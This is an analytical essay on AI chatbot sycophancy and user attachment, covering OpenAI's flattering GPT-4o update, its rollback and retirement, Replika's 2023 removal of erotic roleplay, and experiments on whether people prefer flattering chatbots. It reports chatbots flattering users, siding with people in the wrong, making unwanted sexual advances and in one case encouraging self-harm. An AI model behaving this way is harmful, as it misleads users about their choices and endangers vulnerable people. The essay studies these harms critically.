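When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March called GG. GG was sycophantic too. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman publicly complained had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most extreme flattery but left a good deal in place.

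On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within a day Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he added, "We will watch usage as we think about how long to offer legacy models". Some subscribers were cancelling, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August every paying user could choose GPT-4o again, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. People on the free plan didn't get it back.

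The protesters in August had lost GG, the version of GPT-4o that people used before and after HH, the flattering April update. They weren't asking for HH, which had been ChatGPT's default for only a few days. But the protest doesn't show that they loved an honest model, since GG was also inclined to flatter.

Two studies of the #keep4o posts give a better idea of what the protesters wanted. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many objected to how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one person wrote. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%),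 but the difference for the language of grief was not statistically significant. The link with rights isn't very surprising, because someone who thinks a company has taken away a choice is already close to complaining about rights. But the lack of a clear link with grief suggests that losing a companion and losing a say in the matter were separate grievances.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. About 40% of the interpretable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for thinking the changes were unjustified, and a post could be counted in two categories.

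| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

The table has no line for flattery, and few people would say that flattery was what they loved. Someone who writes that GPT-4o understood her may be describing real sensitivity to what she said, or a readiness to agree with all of it. Readers can't tell which from the posts. The posts also come from a small and committed group. Wu's corpus has about ten posts from each of 6,270 authors, and Lai's has 381 authors. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users by the autumn of 2025. *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* reports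 that ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said in August that usage had risen since the release of GPT-5.

### The final retirement

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, officials gave another reason in internal meetings, which was that the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

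The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o. According to the same report in To Vima, only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Even 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI took the low usage as a sign that few people wanted the model, although it had made the model awkward to reach. It had made a similar mistake in April, when it put a version in front of people and took their frequent use of it as a sign that they liked it.

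More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. Others tried to build their own substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). Outside developers could still pay to use GPT-4o directly, but the newest fixed version on offer dated, according to Wu, from November 2024, so the model that people had been talking to in 2025 was no longer available.

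### Measurement error or commercial incentive?

OpenAI presents the April update as a measurement error. By its account, it wanted a better model, used people's reactions to judge quality, and gave too much weight to "short-term feedback". A fair amount of evidence supports this. The company's written rules already discouraged sycophancy. It gave up the HH version even though that version had done best at bringing users back each day, and GPT-5, its next default model, flattered people less.

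However, the quick rollback is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that cared only about revenue would also have withdrawn a product that people were mocking all over the internet. The retirement of GPT-4o is stronger evidence against a purely commercial explanation, since employees credited that model with big jumps in the number of daily users. But by February 2026 the model also posed a legal risk, as a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harms involving ChatGPT.

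On the commercial reading, OpenAI released HH because users returned to it more often. The company knew about the higher return rate and, according to the Times, gave it more weight than the testers' objections. The pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included the goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's attention to return visits by saying they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", which is often true. None of this proves that anyone at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter people.

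A commercial incentive can lead to flattery without anyone intending it, by affecting which mistakes a company is equipped to notice. OpenAI had been counting returning users for more than two years, but its test for sycophancy was still unfinished, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. If the results had been reversed, with expert testers delighted by HH and ordinary users drifting away, it is hard to imagine OpenAI releasing it without finding out why. An error that loses customers shows up in the figures the company watches most closely, whereas one that pleases them looks like progress. So the April update was probably a measurement error, and the incentive helps to explain why the error was toward flattery and why it got as far as it did.

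That makes one of OpenAI's remedies less reassuring. The company promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", but the value of that promise largely depends on how it measures satisfaction. If Dana renews for a year because her chatbot always sides with her, a retention figure will count her as a satisfied long-term customer.

### What users knew and what they chose

People in the A/B test preferred HH and came back to it more often. This shows clear approval, but it is very poor evidence that they consented to flattery. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update and that its release notes contained too little information about the changes. A tester who returned every day may have enjoyed being flattered, or may have believed the model's answers, in which case he hadn't agreed to flattery.

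Many users objected once the flattery was obvious, which suggests that knowing about it can change people's verdict. But the objectors were the people who post about ChatGPT, and OpenAI never asked other users whether they wanted HH back. Experiments that tell people about the flattery and then ask what they prefer are a better test of whether knowing changes their verdict.

The subscribers who stayed with GPT-4o until February 2026 have a stronger claim to have chosen it knowingly. OpenAI had publicly said that its April version was sycophantic, and in October Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users. These subscribers kept paying and picked the model from a menu each time they began a chat. That took more effort and knowledge than a thumbs-up, so outsiders have more reason to take the choice seriously.

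Even so, in choosing the model they hadn't necessarily chosen each of its habits. A person can want GPT-4o for its warmth without wanting it to endorse her delusions. OpenAI didn't always honour the choice, either. Turley confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever one the user had selected. People who used GPT-4o as a confidant had probably chosen it for those conversations.

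## What did Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023 show about dependence?

OpenAI sold GPT-4o as a general-purpose assistant that some users befriended, whereas Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, marketed its app as a friend, "The AI companion who cares". In February 2023, without warning users, Luka stopped the companions from engaging in erotic roleplay, and many users grieved. Their grief may mean that they had come to depend on the app, in the sense that they would have found it hard to give up their companions even if they had wanted to. If so, their earlier renewals are weak evidence of free choice.

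### What Luka sold

Anyone could chat with a Replika for free. Subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life, could also make the companion a partner or spouse, talk to it by voice and engage in erotic roleplay. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. The app had 2 million users in early 2023, of whom 250,000 paid, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, Reuters, 2023).

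Luka and its customers disagree about what it had promised. Vice described advertisements that portrayed users as lonely and implied that they should pay for erotic roleplay or "spicy selfies". Artem Rodichev, a former head of AI at Replika who now runs another chatbot company, told Tong that Luka emphasised sexual content once it realised that this could increase subscriptions. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied luring anyone with promises of sex. She said that the company had advertised "NSFW" pictures only briefly, and that she didn't consider them sexual because the companions weren't fully naked. The Decoder reported that users collected the advertisements as proof.

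Kuyda also said that users were never meant to get so involved with their companions. But she told New York Magazine for *The Man of Your Dreams*, "We wanted to build Her", which is hard to reconcile with that claim because the film *Her* is about a man who falls in love with his AI assistant.

Other users had the opposite complaint. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of user reviews, includes many complaints from people who had wanted a friend but received sexual advances. One wrote, "Everything was fine until my AI unexpectedly suggested sending sexy pictures". A man told Vice that his Replika had tried to roleplay a rape scene even though he told it to stop. Luka later said it kept adult content behind a paywall, but Vice's sources said free users got it too.

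### An order from Italy and an unannounced change

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*). The Garante objected that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and didn't block people who said they were underage. It was also worried about emotionally vulnerable adults, since Luka promoted the app as a way to improve mood. It gave Luka 20 days to report what the company had done in response.

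Users outside Italy soon found their companions refusing sexual advances, with replies such as "let's change the subject" or "Let's do something we're both comfortable with". Some companions no longer seemed to know who their users were. The change was erratic. Vice's test companion mostly deflected requests for sex one day and proposed a make-out session the next. PC Gamer found no official notice of the change. Kuyda posted only that Luka had added "additional safety measures and filters", without saying what they were. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines.

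Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had been with his companion Lily Rose for three years and had "married" her in the app. "Lily Rose is a shell of her former self", he told Tong. "And what breaks my heart is that she knows it."

### Did the order cause the removal?

Kuyda told Tong that the removal had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with investors. She said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards and to draw the line at "PG-13 romance". According to The Decoder, she also said Luka couldn't yet see how to make the chat both unfiltered and "really safe for everyone".

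The timing and Luka's own letters count against her denial. The refusals began around the time the Garante announced its order, and De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal simply as a response to it. On 31 March 2023, Luka asked the Garante to lift the ban and listed the steps it had taken in response, including limiting sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*. But a company asking for a ban to be lifted has an incentive to present whatever it has done as compliance, and Luka adopted that limit in late March, after it had partly reversed the original removal.

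Some facts support Kuyda. The order covered only Italy and didn't mention removing roleplay. Luka complied by blocking access from Italy, so it had no obvious legal need to change the app elsewhere. Luka also had other reasons to want less sexual content. Vice had reported on the unwanted advances in January, and many large venture capital firms avoid anything close to pornography. The order probably affected the timing, but only Luka's internal records could settle how much it mattered compared with these other pressures.

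### The partial restoration and the fine

On 24 March Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the older version. She said she wanted to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Reuters had quoted her saying that users were never meant to get so involved. Less than a week after that quote, she wrote that for some of them Replika was "the most supportive relationship you have ever experienced", as Vice reported. She told Business Insider (2023) that new users would get no erotic content.

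The cut-off date makes more sense as compensation than as a safety rule, since only earlier users had lost anything. If unfiltered chat was unsafe in February, it was still unsafe for existing users in March. Luka had added an age check to its registration pages, but that can't screen out children who have already registered. The company said it was also working on ways to identify minors from what they wrote.

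In June 2023 the Garante suspended the ban on condition that Luka checked ages and improved its privacy policy. On 10 April 2025 it ruled that Luka had broken European data protection law. It found that, as of 2 February 2023, the company had not identified a legal basis for each way it used people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy that was available only in English, and had no system for checking ages. In its press release of 19 May, the Garante said that the fine was €5 million and that the newer age checks were still deficient. Luka appealed.

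The Garante fined Luka for how it handled data and children, and made no finding that it was wrong to sell affection or to withdraw it. But one of Luka's arguments concerned consent. European law gives special protection to information about matters such as health and sex life. Luka told the Garante that users shared such information with the chatbot spontaneously, and that this amounted to explicit consent to its use. The Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* quotes the same claim from Luka's privacy policy: "By providing sensitive information, you consent to our use of it". By that reasoning, a user who tells her companion that she is depressed has also agreed to let Luka use that information, even though choosing to confide in something that presents itself as a friend is a different decision.

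### How close users felt to their companions

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies on users' relationships with their AI companions and how users reacted to changes in them. In the first, 101 Replika users from Reddit rated eight relationships, including those with a colleague, a close friend, a close relative, a favourite app and their Replika. To measure closeness, the researchers showed them seven pairs of circles, from barely touching to almost completely overlapping, and asked which pair looked most like each relationship. They also asked how satisfied users were with each relationship and whether they could count on the other party when things went wrong. On all three measures, users rated Replika below a close relative and above all the others, including a close friend.

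In the second study, 120 users imagined that various things had permanently ceased to exist. They rated how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn on separate 100-point scales. The average for mourning was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Users also expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, car, voice assistant or game character, though they expected to be as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika (both scored 75).

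The people surveyed were devoted users. The researchers recruited the second group through Replika's official channels with Kuyda's help, which would have missed people who had left in anger. The first group felt about as close to their colleagues as to their favourite apps, so the researchers suggest they may have been more reclusive than most people. The surveys are good evidence that such bonds exist, but not of how common they are among Replika's 2 million users.

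### What changed on Reddit

For their third study, the researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the emotions in each post and compared the results for posts from before and after 3 February.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
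| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |
| Posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |

Total posts quadrupled, so the share of negative posts is more informative than their number. That share rose by about 11 percentage points, from roughly a quarter, and stayed high for nearly a month. It had hardly changed in the same weeks of 2022, and a later update that added a feature called Ask Replika brought no similar rise. The researchers also read 100 posts their software had labelled sad. In 60, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40, they described losing the companion altogether.

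The mental health figures need more care. The fivefold increase took the total from only 4 posts to 63, and the phrases that counted included "I feel alone". After the change, people mentioned refunds five times as often as they used such phrases. Many of them were angry customers, whether or not they were also grieving for a partner. The 3,784 people who posted were only about 0.2% of Replika's users, though some of the worst cases may never have posted.

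### Identity discontinuity

De Freitas and colleagues think that users mourned because they felt their original companion was gone. They call the perception that a companion's persona has changed "identity discontinuity". Butterworth, for example, still had a pink-haired avatar called Lily Rose, but he no longer felt that it was her. The concept comes from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person. They tend to care most about moral character and personality, so a man with dementia who turns cruel may seem more of a stranger to his family than one who forgets their names. A user can feel this kind of loss whether or not the companion was ever a person.

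In an experiment to test this, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion was the same as before, and others that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. These are the average ratings for mourning, out of 100:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
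|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return to the earlier version helped people whose companion had turned cold, but it didn't remove their sense of loss. Among those whose companion was unchanged, the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect that something had changed.

In the last study, 302 users imagined improvements to their companion. One group imagined that it understood language better. The other imagined that it could talk with 8,000 people at once and be deeply in love with 600 of them, much as in the film *Her*. Both groups agreed that the app had become more capable. Mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 after the language improvement and 40 when the companion could love other people.

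In both experiments, people who felt that the companion's identity had changed also reported more mourning. The researchers conclude that the loss of identity caused the mourning. But participants rated both on the same page, after reading about an imaginary event, and people who are upset may be readier to say that the companion's identity has changed. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes better evidence from a survey of real users soon after the February update. Users who perceived a change of identity also reported more mourning and worse wellbeing, though this is still a correlation.

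A version of the research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, compared the removal with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5. De Freitas (2026) reports in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that Replika's users showed more sadness and spoke more often of total loss than ChatGPT's did. ChatGPT users felt less close to their chatbot than to anyone in their lives. How a company sells a product seems to affect what people lose when it changes, although the two companies' customers differed in other ways too.

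### From grief to dependence

Users' grief doesn't by itself show that they depended on their companions, and dependence doesn't by itself show that they didn't choose freely. People grieve for friends, and nobody infers that the friendship was forced on them. In the survey by De Freitas and colleagues, users expected to mourn a pet more than a Replika, yet we don't doubt that people choose to keep their pets.

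People can also choose to depend on someone. A climber who ropes herself to a partner depends on that partner for her life, and may have thought hard about whom to climb with. And someone can depend on something without grieving its loss. A smoker who has tried to give up for years might be delighted if every cigarette in the world disappeared.

Users' mental health may have worsened after the removal because they lost a companion that helped them or because they were withdrawing from a harmful habit, and a Reddit post may not show which. A Norwegian woman in her fifties told a reporter that her companion, Max, had helped her manage lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks, according to an article that Longreads excerpted. If that is true, she would probably get worse without him, as she might if a good therapist retired.

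Evidence from before the removal would be more useful, such as whether users had tried to cut down and failed, given up other relationships, or kept talking to their companions after they stopped enjoying it. Earlier research on Replika, recounted in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), comes closer to this. It found that emotional dependence involved "role-taking", in which users felt that the companion had needs and emotions they had to attend to. A user who stays because she feels responsible for her companion may no longer be doing what she wants. De Freitas suggests that companions which beg users not to leave exploit the same sense of responsibility.

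Acting out of duty doesn't prove dependence either, since people also sit with dull relatives out of duty and endorse doing so. But they know that the relative exists and would be lonely without them. A Replika user has only the app's claim that her companion would be lonely, and the company gains if she believes it. De Freitas thinks that attachment to a companion can be beneficial, and that apps should be prevented from simulating distress to keep people there. Preventing that seems a better aim than preventing attachment itself.

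Butterworth's case shows that grief alone is weak evidence of dependence. He told Tong that the worst part was the isolation, because he couldn't tell anyone what he was grieving about. But on a forum he met a woman in California who had also lost her companion, and they began to roleplay by text, with her as a wolf and him as a bear. He could evidently find some of what he had with Lily Rose in a relationship with a person, though we don't know whether he could have done so while Lily Rose was still available.

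### What users had agreed to

Suppose Dana had subscribed to Replika in the month after her father died. Her consent to start would be fairly ordinary, since she knows that the companion is software and what it costs. She doesn't know how attached she will become, but neither does anyone who makes a new friend. Unlike Dana, though, Luka had watched many users fall in love with their companions. *Alignment Is Not Enough* proposes requiring companies to disclose when they design a system to produce emotional attachment. That would bring her closer to the position of a patient whose doctor mentions the known side effects. It wouldn't help a user who asked for a friend and got sexual advances, because he never agreed to those.

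By the time she is attached, Dana knows much more about what the companion is like, but leaving has become painful. Her consent to *continue* is therefore better informed and less free. Let *v* be what a month of the companion's company is worth to her in dollars, *p* the monthly price and *L* the amount she would pay to avoid the grief of parting. At first she subscribes only if *v* is greater than *p*. Once she is attached and thinking about the next *T* months, she stays as long as

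*v* > *p* − *L*/*T*

Suppose a user pays $20 a month and would pay $120 to avoid the grief of losing her companion. If she looks a year ahead, avoiding that grief is worth $10 a month, so she will stay as long as the companion itself is worth more than $10 a month to her. Luka would see the same $20 payment as before. Her first payment was evidence that she valued the companion at $20 a month or more, but a renewal a year later shows only that she values it at more than $10.

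Human relationships have an *L* too, and few people would want to love someone they could leave without pain. But a friend of Dana's would usually dread losing her as well, which would give him some reason not to take advantage of her dread, while Luka would lose only her subscription if she left.

Consent to unilateral change is a separate issue. App users generally expect updates, so Dana could hardly object if Luka fixed a bug. But what people consent to depends on how it is described, and "updates" doesn't naturally cover waking up to find that her partner now rejects her advances. Luka didn't need her permission to stop offering erotic roleplay, just as a theatre doesn't need permission to close a play. But a theatre announces the closing date and refunds people who have booked. Some Replika users reported getting refunds, but someone who bought a lifetime subscription in January had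 paid in advance for a relationship that changed within weeks.

The wording of the refusals made this worse. "Let's do something we're both comfortable with" presented Luka's decision as the companion's reluctance. Users described feeling rejected, which is reasonable when a companion that was willing the week before turns them down. A plain notice from Luka would still have disappointed them, but they would have known who made the decision.

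The law offered users little help. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* notes that consumer law protects people from undue pressure but does little about companions that are disclosed as artificial and work as promoted. *Alignment Is Not Enough* would restrict companies from changing a companion's persona without the user's consent and require them to support users through the transition. Giving users a complete veto would go too far. Scientific American reported that before Luka retrained its models on self-harm, a user asked about cutting themselves with a razor and a Replika said they should. No company should have to preserve that behavior because a user is attached to the companion. Requiring companies to give notice, a reason and time to say goodbye would be much easier to justify. Yet *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed a way for these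 relationships to end.

### Selling the same companion twice

When Lily Rose's responses turned cold, Butterworth could have moved to another companion app, but no other company could sell him Lily Rose. Many firms compete to sell a first companion, but once a user is attached to a particular one, its provider has no competitors. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to a product's withdrawal among the harmful traits of companions. A human partner may also leave, but a third party doesn't normally own that partner and charge a subscription for access.

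Luka could therefore sell an attachment, withdraw it and sell it back within two months. No one reported an extra charge for the option to return, but adult content remained a paid feature, so a subscriber who had cancelled would have had to pay again. That user would be paying both for the companion's company and for an end to the grief its removal had caused. One user wrote in a Reddit post quoted by PC Gamer that what remained of his companion was a "brain damaged husk Luka keeps alive to lure me back".

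There is no good evidence that Luka planned it that way. A company trying to raise the value of its product would probably not do so by provoking hundreds of refund demands and headlines about suicide hotlines, and then refuse to sell the restored feature to new customers. It seems much more likely that Luka misjudged what it had sold and tried to limit the damage. But whatever Luka intended, users had reason to worry that it could happen again.

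Users who switched back in March had lived with their companion, lost it for seven weeks and learned that the company could change it overnight. Their decision was therefore better informed than any decision to subscribe in 2022. But they made it while they were grieving, and the only seller was the company that had caused their grief.

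## Do people still want flattery when they recognise it and have lived with it?

In March 2023, the Replika users who switched their companions back had a fair idea of what they were choosing. But nobody could compare them with similar people who knew less, or who weren't grieving. Experiments allow such comparisons. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups randomly assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots, some for a few minutes and some for weeks, and asked which ones they liked, trusted and wanted to use again.

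### Trusting a chatbot that takes your side

In March 2026, *Science* published experiments on flattering advice about quarrels by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, titled *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's voters had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did.

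The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much sycophancy changed these ratings.

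| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own quarrels. Even there, a single conversation shifted people's ratings of how right they were by a full point.

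People also rated answers from the chatbot that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted that chatbot 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back to it with similar questions. These differences are modest, and the last one is based on what people said they would do.

Many participants don't seem to have realised that the chatbot was flattering them. They often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, the more objective people thought their adviser was, the more it affected their judgement. Someone who thinks a biased adviser is impartial has not consented to the bias, even if she likes the advice.

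Cheng and colleagues also tested whether knowing that advice comes from an AI weakens the effect of flattery. They showed 801 people the same AI-written replies but told some participants that a person had written them. People who believed they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but the flattering replies shifted their view of the dispute just as much as everyone else's.

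Telling people that an AI wrote the reply leaves out the most important fact here, which is that the AI would also have agreed with the other side. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a general distrust of AI doesn't protect people from flattery, but it doesn't show what a warning about flattery would do. Dana typed "always take my side" herself, so she knows, as these participants did not, that the AI would agree with her whichever side she took.

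### How users notice flattery, and how they rate its absence

Some users recognise AI flattery without a label pointing it out. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Users noticed stock praise at the start of answers, compared ChatGPT with rival chatbots, or caught it reversing itself when they rephrased a question. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup gave it deliberately bad business ideas, and it approved of them all.

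Users can also misjudge when a model is flattering them. Another user was sure that GPT-4o had been objective in its April release and became too agreeable after May. If they meant April 2025, they had it nearly backwards, because OpenAI withdrew that April's update for sycophancy.

Not everyone who recognised flattery rejected it. Noshin and colleagues report that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often deliberately sought affirming answers. These users resemble Dana more than any experimental participant does, since they know what they are getting and want it. Others knew and disapproved but carried on. A user with health anxiety described asking for illness statistics, knowing they would set off a spiral of worry, and complained that ChatGPT provided them without question. About 9% of the discussions included serious concern about sycophancy and 1.4% mentioned something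 like addiction, though these are rough counts based on keywords. The researchers also searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so their data can't show how many ordinary users notice it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* shows how people react when a chatbot flatters them less than usual. The researchers gave each of 200 people one of four versions of the same model and had them discuss three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. One version had no special instructions, another put accuracy before agreement, and the other two had instructions to be sycophantic, one milder and one stronger.

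Participants gave the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). Adding sycophancy to the ordinary version did not significantly change the ratings. In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic 9%.

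Participants never saw those test results, and the policy questions had no agreed right answer, so nobody knowingly chose falsehood over truth. The accuracy-first instructions may also have changed the chatbot's manner, so *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* can't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. In a second study, 198 people revised their own emails with help from one of the four versions, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used. For simple emails, at least, frankness somewhat lowered people's approval of the chatbot without detectably improving the work.

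### Advice that flatters and still informs

The experiment that most challenges the usual worry comes from the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, including dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, and giving part of $3 to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away, talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

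If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, a chat should drive apart those who start with opposite leanings. The researchers therefore measured the gap

*G* = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

and compared *G* with and without a chat. Without one, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations, a unit that expresses how much people's choices on a task normally vary. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot it was 0.22 smaller, so the conversation closed about a fifth of the gap. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Few people saw this coming. Of 249 researchers whom the economists surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

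The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in every task. But the other 38% evidently helped. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors were about 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat. That is a small improvement, but the conversations lasted only three minutes.

Flattery affected participants. The chatbot with extra instructions devoted 77% of its considerations to the user's side. When participants used this chatbot, the convergence almost disappeared, and the gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

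Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a certain amount of flattery and correct for it. Suppose Dana's second kitchen would lose $10,000 a year, and her chatbot adds $15,000 to any forecast she hopes will be good, so it forecasts a $5,000 profit. If she has learned to subtract $15,000, she correctly expects a $10,000 loss. If she then turns up the flattery and the chatbot adds $30,000, but she still subtracts only $15,000, she expects a $5,000 profit and so signs the lease.

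One finding fits this account. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less, as they would if experience teaches users how much to discount. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and nobody asked participants whether they were discounting anything. Discounting also works only while the chatbot's answers still depend on the facts. If it calls every plan bold and well judged, Dana can't tell from its praise whether hers is good.

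The economists also tested whether people wanted more flattery. After each chat, participants rated it and said whether they would like the same chatbot again later, knowing that the researchers would act on some of these choices. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, from an average of 65%, but that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. These tiny differences are good evidence that people had no strong desire for more flattery, but much weaker evidence that more of it puts them off.

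They also don't show that people like the present amount of flattery best. Conlon and Schwardmann write that existing models may already be close to what users find ideal, but their participants never tried a chatbot that flattered less than the ordinary one.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The economists' results appear to contradict those published in Science, but the two teams made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed people's behaviour with one that criticised it. Everyone in their experiments received a reply, so the one-point difference after real conflicts could mean that flattery made one group more self-righteous, that criticism made the other humbler, or both. They tried to write neutral replies as a middle case, but readers often took those as approval too.

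Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group that got no chatbot advice, and for their tasks ordinary chatbot advice seems to be better than none. In both experiments, more sycophancy pushed people towards what they already thought.

They also asked about different parts of life. People have little pride invested in a stranger's tax bill, and even the economists' more moral tasks, such as sharing $3, are much less personal than hearing that you treated your sister badly. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity is involved. Dana faces both kinds of decision. An ordinary chatbot may well improve her thinking about the lease compared with no advice, but her standing instruction probably removes much of that benefit. For the quarrel over the funeral, the evidence from Science is closer to her situation and more worrying.

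The choice of comparison also explains why people seem to love flattery in some studies and seem indifferent to it in others. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had a brief conversation about a personal problem with each of three unlabelled chatbots, in random order: one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random.

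| Study | What the researchers compared the flattering chatbot with | How people responded to the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical reply | Trusted it more and were readier to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral and a challenging chatbot | 54.6% chose it |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | The same model without special instructions | Rated it about the same |
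| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | Liked it very slightly less |

People reward a chatbot for being more agreeable than a critic or a neutral adviser, but hardly at all for being more agreeable than the products they already use. The simplest explanation is that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the present level and then flattens. That gives providers little reason to make chatbots either more flattering or franker.

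In the choice experiment, people who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. So at least some of them weren't mistaking comfort for good advice. But they might have felt less understood if they had learned that it would have backed them whatever they had done. Nobody told the participants which chatbot was sycophantic, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds.

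### Are chatbots becoming more flattering?

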